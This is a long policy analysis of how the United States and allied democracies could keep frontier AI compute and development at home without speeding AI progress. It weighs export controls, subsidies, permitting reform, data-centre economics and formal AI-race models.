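# Policies for concentrating frontier AI development in the United States and allied democracies without speeding it up

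## What is to be centralised, and why speed counts as a cost

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A small number of companies do this work, most of them American and most of the others Chinese. Many policymakers and researchers want it to stay in the United States and allied democracies: the coalition, for short. (The Gulf monarchies host American AI projects, but they are not democracies and do not count towards the coalition.)

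Many policies that would keep frontier AI in the coalition work by making it easier to build there, so they also make AI advance faster. People who think safety research and public institutions already lag behind the technology see that as a harm. Others think speed is harmless, or even protective.

### What frontier AI is made from

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers set those numbers by running huge amounts of text, images and other data through the model, a process called training. They then run copies of the finished model to answer questions or write code, which is called inference. Both stages need computing power, or compute, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of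 three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. All three depend on skilled people.

Governments can steer compute more easily than the rest. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can make another for almost nothing, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they draw so much electricity, and that officials can count chips and measure what they do. There are also so few suppliers that a government can influence the whole industry through two or three of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia, the American chip designer, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute.

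### Centralisation by country and by project

"Centralising" AI can mean two things. Centralisation by country means a larger share of frontier development takes place within the coalition, however many firms do it. Centralisation by project means fewer organisations develop frontier AI, in the extreme case only one.

The United States today has a great deal of the first and little of the second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American-owned developers at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. (Epoch AI is a research group that keeps databases on AI.) OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, but no single developer dominates. All five are American companies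 or parts of one, and they compete hard. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which is also inside the coalition.)

The reverse case, in which one joint project replaces several national ones but the work is spread over many countries, exists only as a proposal. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for mid-sized "bridge powers" to pool their compute, researchers and data in one partnership, and cites Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents.

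People often conflate the two meanings in public debate, perhaps because a single American national project would pursue both at once, but they carry different risks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on artificial general intelligence, argues tentatively against merging the western projects, mainly because one project would hold so much power. That objection concerns the number of projects, so it doesn't apply to moving a data centre from Abu Dhabi to Texas.

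### Location, ownership and use

Even "in the United States" is ambiguous, because a data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve a customer in a third. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Chinese companies also rent hardware, often abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign machines supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, most of it from three sites in Johor, Malaysia. That same month, the American company Oracle cancelled a reported plan to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese firm Tencent after US officials objected.

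Each position brings a different kind of control. The host government can tax the operator, inspect the building and set conditions. The owner can decide whom to serve, and the user gets the AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, points out that a country hosting a Microsoft data centre does not control the models trained there and still depends on foreign suppliers for chips and updates. Use probably matters most to who leads at the frontier, but it is the hardest of the three to observe, and the best-known statistics are based on location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind many of those statistics, also warns against equating location with control.

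### How compute divides between countries

The published shares differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI added up the performance of the large AI clusters it could identify and grouped them by location. For a newer figure, in *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to trace chips to the country where they ended up. For ownership, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates Chinese companies' holdings, and another Epoch AI analysis adds up those of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

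| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute supplied since 2022, by destination | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |

According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the European Union had less than 5 per cent of advanced AI compute in 2025 and China had 14 per cent. The coalition's share is therefore very largely American currently.

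The estimate of a three-quarters American share comes from a cluster count that covers only part of the world's machines. A chart in Abecassis and colleagues, with proportions close to the same 75-15-5 split, shows about 1.4 million H100 equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 together. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. If the chart rests on the same kind of count, as seems likely, the percentages describe less than a tenth of what exists. The gaps are worst for China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The customs method works quite differently and gives nearly the same American share, which is reassuring.

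Smuggling makes the Chinese numbers even less certain, and the ownership figure in the table excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

The American share of the world's AI compute seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter reporting Epoch's data, gives the United States 60 to 63 per cent of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Some of the apparent effect of policies to concentrate compute in America would therefore have happened without them.

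A share of compute is also not the same as a share of the frontier. The five American-owned developers together used about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total, which fits Epoch AI's view that the top laboratories don't hold most AI compute. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly sixteen times as much compute. (The table implies a ratio of five to fourteen, depending on the row.) ChinaTalk's explanation is that followers have an easier task than leaders, because they can copy known methods, train their models on the outputs of better ones (distillation), or steal the weights.

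### The case for a democratic lead, and the doubts

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make this case partly by pointing to the risk of accidents. They argue that the conditions behind the Chernobyl disaster, including secrecy, targets set by the centre and fear of reporting bad news, are the ones safety researchers least want around powerful AI. A free press, courts and elected legislatures make it harder to hide a failure. The analogy has some force, but it fits a state programme better than it fits China's present industry, where private companies do much of the work and most publish their best models for anyone to download. Companies that publish their models may still hide accidents.

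The other part concerns power. A state that trains and runs military AI on its own soil need not fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off in a crisis. AI could also remove two old checks on an authoritarian ruler: the need for skilled workers, who may demand rights, and the need for an army, which may turn on the government. Cheap automated surveillance would help the regime last. The paper also argues that a comfortable lead would reduce the pressure on democracies to compromise on safety.

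That last argument depends on democracies using their lead to work on safety. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, doubts they would, noting that the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". One statement about economic growth is weak evidence, but Kraus presents it as an example of a wider shift in what governments discuss when they meet about AI.

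Allies also worry about the United States itself. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness for countries without their own frontier AI. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, hold back its best models or threaten to end the service. If they abstain, they fall behind economically and militarily. The Carnegie paper calls allied worries about American reliability understandable, and it compares a bloc that hosts much of the world's compute to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. That comparison would not reassure allies such as France or South Korea. The coalition's members also have different interests, so the bridge powers' partnership could keep the coalition's share high while lowering America's part of it.

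Concentrating development could also provoke rivals. In a note it calls rough, Forethought suggests that merging the western projects into one might lead China to merge its own, try harder to steal model weights, or even blockade Taiwan, where the chips come from. An open campaign to keep frontier AI out of Chinese hands could plausibly draw some of the same responses, even with five American companies still competing.

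### Who pays for speed

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The speed externality is the cost that faster AI progress puts on such people, mainly by leaving less time for safety work and preparation. The gain from being early is private and easy to measure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre full of recent Nvidia chips can earn nearly $200 million a month at current prices, so each month saved is worth a great deal to its owner. The lost month of preparation has no market price, but researchers lose time to find ways to check whether a model is safe, legislators lose time to write rules, and workers lose time to prepare for changes to their jobs. Citizens of countries with no frontier developer lose this time too, and they have no vote over the governments that regulate one.

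Competition makes this worse, because a company that pauses on its own may lose its place. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a study along these lines. One of the researchers, Bueno de Mesquita, concludes from it that AI firms may sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

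There are two fair objections. First, developers bear part of the risk themselves, so they have some reason to be careful. Second, if AI would speed up the discovery of medicines, a government that slows it down harms patients everywhere, who did not choose that either. These objections make the net size of the externality uncertain, and someone who expects large benefits and small dangers could reasonably conclude that faster development is better for bystanders.

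The current US administration leans towards speed, and titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours quote David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that America is six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". The fear is that if America slows and China does not, an authoritarian government will build the most powerful technology in history. But this argument is about the size of the lead, and setting China back a month widens it as much as moving America forward a month. 80,000 Hours also argue that China keeps up partly because it has American chips, so the United States may have more room to slow down than Sacks's remark implies.

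A more radical argument is that speed lowers the danger itself. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* describes a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, "Existential Risk and Growth", which finds that faster technological progress is often safer in the long run because humanity spends less time in each dangerous phase. If safe AI is ten steps away, taking them in five years leaves less time for disaster than taking them in twenty.

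Whether that is right depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose, for illustration, that each year spent on the way carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 5 per cent over five years and about 18 per cent over twenty, so going faster is safer. Now suppose instead that each step carries a 1 per cent chance. Ten steps then carry a total risk of nearly 10 per cent at any speed. If each step is also more dangerous when people have had less time to prepare for it, going faster increases the risk. Those who worry about speed mostly have this last case in mind. An AI system that its makers cannot control would be a danger of this kind, whereas a long period in which criminals can misuse half-protected systems is more like the first case. The real risk surely includes some of each, in proportions nobody has measured.

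AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* also lists some narrower objections to slowing down, which concern safety research. Fast work now might make progress smoother, or force it to be slower later. Safety work might be of little use until the dangerous systems are nearly here, in which case the best plan is to get close quickly and then stop. That plan needs someone who is able to stop at the right moment, which is hardest in a close race.

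Phillips-Robins and colleagues try to avoid this dispute by arguing that democracies need to improve their position relative to their rivals, but that the world does not need a faster AI buildout overall. But they mainly recommend that democracies bring data centres into operation sooner. Unless those projects displace others elsewhere, this increases the world's total compute as well as the democracies' share.

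## How to judge a policy: its effect on share and its effect on pace

Two effects matter for each policy, both measured against what would have happened without it. The share effect is the change in the coalition's share of frontier compute or capability. The pace effect is the change in how fast the most advanced AI develops. If a government pays for a data centre that a company would have built in the same place and the same year anyway, both effects are zero.

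Governments can try to raise the coalition's share in six ways. They can move compute, for instance by persuading a company to build in Ohio or Norway rather than in the Gulf. They can deny it to others, usually with export controls, which are legal rules that forbid sending an item abroad or require a licence for it. They can add to it with subsidies. The other three ways don't change the number or location of chips. Governments can set security rules to protect what the compute produces, above all the models' weights. They can merge several laboratories into one project, which pools their machines and staff. And they can restrict how developers use the compute they already have by limiting the size or timing of training runs.

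One policy often works in several ways. Faster building permits, for example, attract some data centres that would otherwise have been built abroad, and allow others to be built years earlier.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical world with 120 units of AI compute, the coalition has 96, China has 18 and everyone else has 6, so the coalition's share is 80 per cent. The examples that follow differ in what happens to three units.

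An export control might stop three units from reaching China. The manufacturer may then not make them, or may sell them inside the coalition instead, depending largely on how short of chips the coalition's buyers are. A subsidy might instead pay for three new units. Or an American firm might move three units it runs in a third country to the United States.

| What happens to three units | Coalition | World | Coalition's share | Compute available to coalition firms |
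|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting point) | 96 | 120 | 80.0% | – |
| Denied to China and never made | 96 | 117 | 82.1% | unchanged |
| Denied to China and resold in the coalition | 99 | 120 | 82.5% | up 3.1% |
| Added by a subsidy | 99 | 123 | 80.5% | up 3.1% |
| Moved by a US firm from a third country | 99 | 120 | 82.5% (by location) | unchanged |

Resale and relocation lead to the same share, but only resale gives the coalition's developers more chips. The firm that moves its machines home trains the same models at the same speed as before. If we count chips by who uses them, the coalition had 99 units all along, so the move doesn't affect its share either and only changes which government has authority over the building.

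The subsidy does worst on this test. It adds as much to the coalition's compute as resale does, but raises the coalition's share by half a point instead of two and a half. To reach 82.1 per cent, the share that results from denying three units outright, a subsidy would have to pay for nearly 14 units, and the coalition's compute would grow by 14 per cent. The subsidy has so little effect on share because the coalition already has most of the world's compute. When a bloc holds 80 per cent, taking a unit away from everyone else raises its share about four times as much as adding a unit of its own. The two would have about the same effect if the bloc held half.

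An increase of 3.1 per cent is small for this industry. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows by 3.1 per cent in about a week. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, at 2.5 times a year, and would take twelve days to grow by the same percentage. A single gift of three units therefore brings later developments forward by a week or two. A policy that adds an extra 3 per cent every year, on top of earlier additions, brings them forward by another week or two each year.

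The example assumes that all the leading developers are in the coalition, so that taking compute away from China does not slow the frontier. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead, denying it chips would slow the frontier as well as raise the coalition's share. Even now, denying China chips may slow the frontier slightly, because Chinese laboratories publish methods that American ones can use.

It also assumes that more compute in the coalition means faster progress, but that depends partly on who gets the compute. Most AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, so three extra units could easily go to a company that does no frontier work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the leading laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on global chip production, and a general chip subsidy would have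 a larger effect on pace than it has today.

### How strongly compute drives progress

Few people doubt that compute matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that, if the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing about fivefold a year, the largest runs of 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times as much as those at the time of the report. People disagree about how much progress there would be without that growth.

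Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They divided the differences between models into the parts due to training compute, progress shared by all developers, the individual developer (its "secret sauce") and a remainder specific to each model. Compute explains only about a third of the variation across all the models, but 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier. The compute used to train the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5.

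In their data, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79. The 3.1 per cent change in compute in the worked example would therefore change the score of a model at 50 per cent by about a quarter of a percentage point.

The data stop in March 2025, and the compute estimates are based on a model's size and the amount of training data, so they miss much of what developers have since done to train models to reason. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and suggests better data is the more likely explanation. The essay estimates that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Taken at face value, the tenfold estimate would make software a bigger contributor than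 the fivefold growth in compute.

But software progress may itself need compute, because developers find better methods by running experiments, which use a great many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs. The rest went on experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product.

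Some methods also help mainly at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Those improvements, together with others described in the literature, made training less than 100 times more efficient at small scale.

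The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times more efficient at one level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that this switch and a better balance between model size and training data produced 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale). If they are right, much of the apparent gain from better algorithms depends on scale, and a company with few chips cannot get the same benefit by reading the same papers. Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers extrapolate from their experiments to models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute.

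Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this dependence into a formula. They measure progress by the time horizon, a yardstick from the research organisation METR: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow together, then in the long run

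growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and λ/β is how strongly algorithmic progress responds to growth in experimental compute. Both are constants, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, the authors project that AI able to complete month-long tasks 50% of the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. METR has since measured a shorter doubling time than the seven months the authors started from, so the four-year delay is more informative than the dates. The formula fits the data well, but the authors tested it on only two families of models and do not call the evidence decisive.

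Their result assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. That may stop being true once AI systems do much of the research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, and gets opposite answers from two versions of its model. In one, labour substitutes well for compute, so many AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more chips. The other accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and finds that extra researchers achieve very little without extra compute.

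Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could accelerate by itself, with no growth in compute or human staff, only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the current figure is 9 per cent and rising. If it passed 15 per cent, the calculations above in days and weeks would no longer hold, because a small head start could grow. For now, it seems reasonable to assume that extra compute for frontier developers speeds up frontier progress roughly in proportion.

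### Speeding up now to slow down later

A faster frontier has so far counted against a policy, but some of the lost time might be regained later. Forethought points out that the larger America's lead, the less it needs to race, so faster American development now could allow slower development later. It thinks slowing down would be most valuable between AI that matches human abilities and AI that far exceeds them, when safety and governance work matters most.

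Suppose, for illustration, that the coalition will reach some dangerous level of capability in 36 months and China in 42. The coalition can then stop for six months without losing its lead, so it has until month 42 to make the next step safe. If a subsidy brings the coalition's arrival forward to month 30, it can stop for twelve months, but the deadline is still month 42. The total time available is the same, but the coalition spends six more months of it working with the dangerous systems and six fewer on early preparation.

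That is a good trade for researchers if they learn much more from the real systems than from weaker ones. It is less good for legislators and workers, who may need the early months just as much. An export control that delays China by six months gives the coalition the same twelve-month lead and also moves the deadline to month 48.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of how a race affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

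The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

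In equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each one weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly greater risk of disaster if it wins. These balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely.

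If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It can take precautions up to *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its capability lead over the second-best team and *e* is the enmity between teams. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is two in three with two teams and five in six with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk with two teams to about 42 per cent.

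One less intuitive result is that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. Another is that adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are many teams.

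The case with public capabilities is the closest to a national lead. With full enmity, a gap of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and a gap of 0.6 gives 0.6, so a longer lead means more safety. But the formula contains only the gap, so the model supports denying chips to a rival as much as building faster. The model also doesn't include the passage of time. Teams receive their capabilities by chance and choose their precautions once, so it cannot represent a country that hurries now in order to wait later, or a follower that responds by trying harder.

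*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a newer model that adds uncertainty about the technology. If both countries in the model pause, the frontrunner's chance of eventually winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty. A lead equal to the uncertainty gives the frontrunner a 73 per cent chance, and a lead twice as large gives 88 per cent. A government may therefore be unwilling to pause even with a lead that looks comfortable, if it thinks the next advance is hard to predict.

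### Why a lead may not buy time

The rival may speed up too. If the subsidy that brings the coalition's arrival forward to month 30 also frightens China into arriving in month 36, the lead is six months again, but the deadline has moved from month 42 to month 36 and everyone has half a year less. Forethought adds that merging the western projects could even shrink the lead, because China might be better at merging its own.

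Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often, and that they also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. Volunteers in a game are weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act, but the behaviour makes sense wherever taking risks is a way to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept even a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. A race would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

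Export controls may also provoke a rival to speed up, but a rival with fewer chips is less able to do so. This objection is therefore stronger against policies that build up the leader.

Even if the coalition keeps its lead, it may never use that lead for safety. Forethought observes that a government that has justified its haste by the need to beat China may find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

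Commercial pressures would remain too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: developers discount the future, they do not bear all the risk they create, and they are in a contest. A longer lead reduces only the third. A developer with no rival would still prefer revenue this year to revenue next year and impose part of the risk on other people.

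A lead over China also does not end competition between companies within the coalition. OpenAI cannot safely use a one-year national lead to slow down if Google DeepMind or Anthropic would overtake it within months. The companies could agree to slow down together, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives one reason such an agreement might fail. Firms develop models internally before releasing them, and the longer that delay, the further a firm can get ahead before its competitors can respond, and the more it gains by cheating. Some companies briefly paused training in 2026, but mostly after security incidents rather than because they judged themselves comfortably ahead.

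The argument for speeding up now is therefore strongest when the leading developers are already bound to slow down later, for example by a law that stops training at a defined level of capability. Without such a commitment, speeding up gives up months now for a later slowdown that may never happen, so a faster frontier should count against a policy.

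## Keeping frontier data centres on US soil

Faster permits, public land, earlier grid connections and on-site gas turbines make it quicker to build data centres in the United States, which can add compute. A policy that requires or persuades companies to keep their frontier work in the country, instead of putting some of it abroad, only moves compute, as in the earlier worked example, and delays it if the American site has to wait for electricity.

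How much the two policies differ depends on whether the industry is short of chips or electricity. When chips are scarce, they all get installed somewhere, so faster permits in Ohio mostly draw chips away from other places. When electricity is scarce, some chips sit unused, and a new site with power adds to the world's total compute. So as electricity gets scarcer, faster building at home adds more compute and relocates less. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes electricity replacing chips as the main bottleneck, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that power is now his company's biggest problem. The change is probably incomplete, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction and can still go to another buyer when a project runs late.

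### The executive orders of 2025

In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the first of two executive orders on the subject. Its stated aim was to keep frontier AI development in the United States. The Defense and Energy departments each had to look for at least three sites on their land to lease to companies for frontier data centres. The leases would set a target of starting construction by January 2026 and reaching full operation by the end of 2027.

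Companies would lease land and get quick approvals. In return, they would have to pay all the costs, including market rent, and buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour. They would also have to follow security standards for model weights and sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government body, on testing their models.

President Trump revoked that order in July 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) cites the order's diversity and climate requirements as the reason. The replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them.

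Under the July order, agencies are to exempt more projects from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires them to study the environmental effects of what they approve. Federal aid that covers less than half of a project's cost no longer normally triggers a review. Large projects can join FAST-41, a programme in which agencies coordinate their reviews and publish a single timetable. The Energy, Interior and Defense departments are to offer land.

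The July order has no clean-power rule and no terms on the security or testing of models. It also lets projects qualify at 100 megawatts, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider large but too small for frontier training. Neither order stops an American company from building abroad.

By late 2026 the results were mostly sites, invitations to bid and plans. Mondaq's *Environmental Permitting For AI Data Centers*, a law firm's summary from May 2026, reports that the Energy Department named four sites the day after Trump signed his order and that the Air Force later sought tenants for about 3,100 acres on five bases. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed letting builders start work before getting an air permit.

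In July 2026 the Energy Department announced a $100 billion campus at a former uranium enrichment site in Paducah, Kentucky, as Tamborrino reported in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026). TAG24's *Trump to use historic federal land to build massive new project* adds that NextEra, a power company, is funding the campus and will build two gigawatts of gas generation there, about the output of two nuclear power stations. The Paducah announcement was the third such announcement of the year, after a ten-gigawatt project in March and a one-gigawatt project earlier in July.

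The first data centre entered FAST-41 in April 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026), it is two new buildings on an existing campus near Richmond, Virginia, where construction should begin by January 2028 if approvals are granted on schedule. Under Biden's timetable, the federal sites would have been fully running by then. The council that manages FAST-41 reports that its projects get a decision nearly 18 months sooner than comparable ones, but its past projects were mostly in energy, transport and broadband, so it is still unclear how much time data centres would save.

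Federal orders also affect only some of the approvals a project needs. States issue many air and water permits, and local governments control zoning. Building on public land can require a new land-use plan, with its own NEPA review. *Trump Calls for Rapid Expansion of AI Data Centers*, an advocacy newsletter by tdefender, reports a lawsuit over a data centre on public land near Boulder City, Nevada, that may test how far the administration can go.

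### Electricity from the grid and on site

Connecting to the grid is the slowest step for most operators. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new American power sources took an average of five years to connect in 2023, compared with less than two between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers, which change the voltage, take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five.

Some requests in the queue for power are for data centres that won't be built, because companies apply in several places at once. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of data-centre requests when they have to pay. Texas lets power plants connect before it has finished upgrading the lines, and tells them to cut their output when the lines are overloaded. Connections there take two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

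Another reform would connect data centres sooner if they agree to use less power at peak times. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centres could reduce their demand 1 per cent of the time, American and European grids could take about 110 gigawatts of new data centres. For comparison, Epoch AI expects AI data centres worldwide to use a little over 100 gigawatts by 2030. This reform may be the cheapest way to build faster at home, so it could also have one of the largest effects on the pace of AI development.

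Many companies install gas turbines or engines on site, called behind-the-meter power, instead of waiting for a grid connection, and hope to connect later. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for on-site turbines within two weeks of applying. But on-site gas costs more than grid power, pollutes the local air and works less well for sites that need several gigawatts. Large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Easier gas permits may therefore mostly affect who gets the turbines, at least until manufacturers can make more.

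### What a year's delay costs

Time to power is the wait between a data centre's approval and its first running chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out how much this wait matters. They estimate the value of a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips over a twelve-year life in the United States, the UAE, India and seven American allies. The model includes construction and running costs, taxes, and income from renting out chips at a rate that starts at $10 an hour and falls as the chips age. They discount later years at about 6 per cent a year.

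Each country's estimated time to power is the average of two cases. In one, the operator burns gas for power until the grid connection arrives, and in the other it waits for the grid. These take 18 and 30 months in the United States, for an average of 24 months. The UAE's average is about 22 months.

A one-year delay costs the American data centre about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion total value, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The loss is much smaller than a year's revenue, which would be over $2 billion, because the delay postpones income instead of cancelling it. Discounting accounts for almost all of the loss, since $10 billion a year from now is worth about $9.43 billion today at a 6 per cent discount rate. The estimate does not seem to include what a frontier developer loses if a rival trains a better model first, so the real cost to such a company is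 probably higher.

| Scenario | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Current timelines, no war | UAE first, United States second, 3.5% apart |
| US projects nine months faster | United States first |
| US projects one year slower | United States fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| Short Gulf war: UAE six months slower, higher building and insurance costs | UAE 1.7% behind the United States |
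| Long Gulf war: UAE a year slower, costs higher still | UAE sixth, 7.8% behind the United States |

These rankings are rough. For the United States, the researchers had usable dates for 20 projects, which took 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power, and they added five months to both figures to be cautious. For most other countries they had only a few examples. They also assume that a data centre earns the same everywhere. The two-month gap between the UAE and the United States could easily be an error. The timelines also begin after the early land permits, so they would leave out part of the time that federal permit reform saves.

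If the results are roughly right, speeding up projects is a clumsy way to keep data centres at home. The UAE's 3.5 per cent advantage is worth about $350 million per data centre. Its two-month head start accounts for only about $100 million of that, so the rest must come from other differences, such as taxes. American projects would therefore have to become nine months faster for the United States to overtake the UAE. A reform that achieved this would speed up all American projects, including the great majority that companies would have built in the United States anyway, in order to win a few data centres from the Gulf.

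A rule that frontier training must stay in the United States would affect only projects that would otherwise have gone abroad. Before the war, it would have cost their owners about $350 million for every 100 megawatts, or around $900 million if the American site were also a year late. The rule would also slow frontier development a little. If it left a tenth of a leading developer's compute waiting for power, the developer would be set back about three and a half weeks, with frontier training compute growing fivefold a year.

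Because saving a year is worth so much to companies, governments can also ask for something in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest fast lanes for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. A government could also ask for the model testing and security for model weights in Biden's order, and a company that stands to gain $550 million could afford a good deal of both. Frontier development would still speed up, but the public would get some safety work in exchange. The July order speeds up projects without setting those conditions.

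### The Gulf alternative

In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. More than a year later, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) still describes the data centres in both countries as plans that might not be realised.

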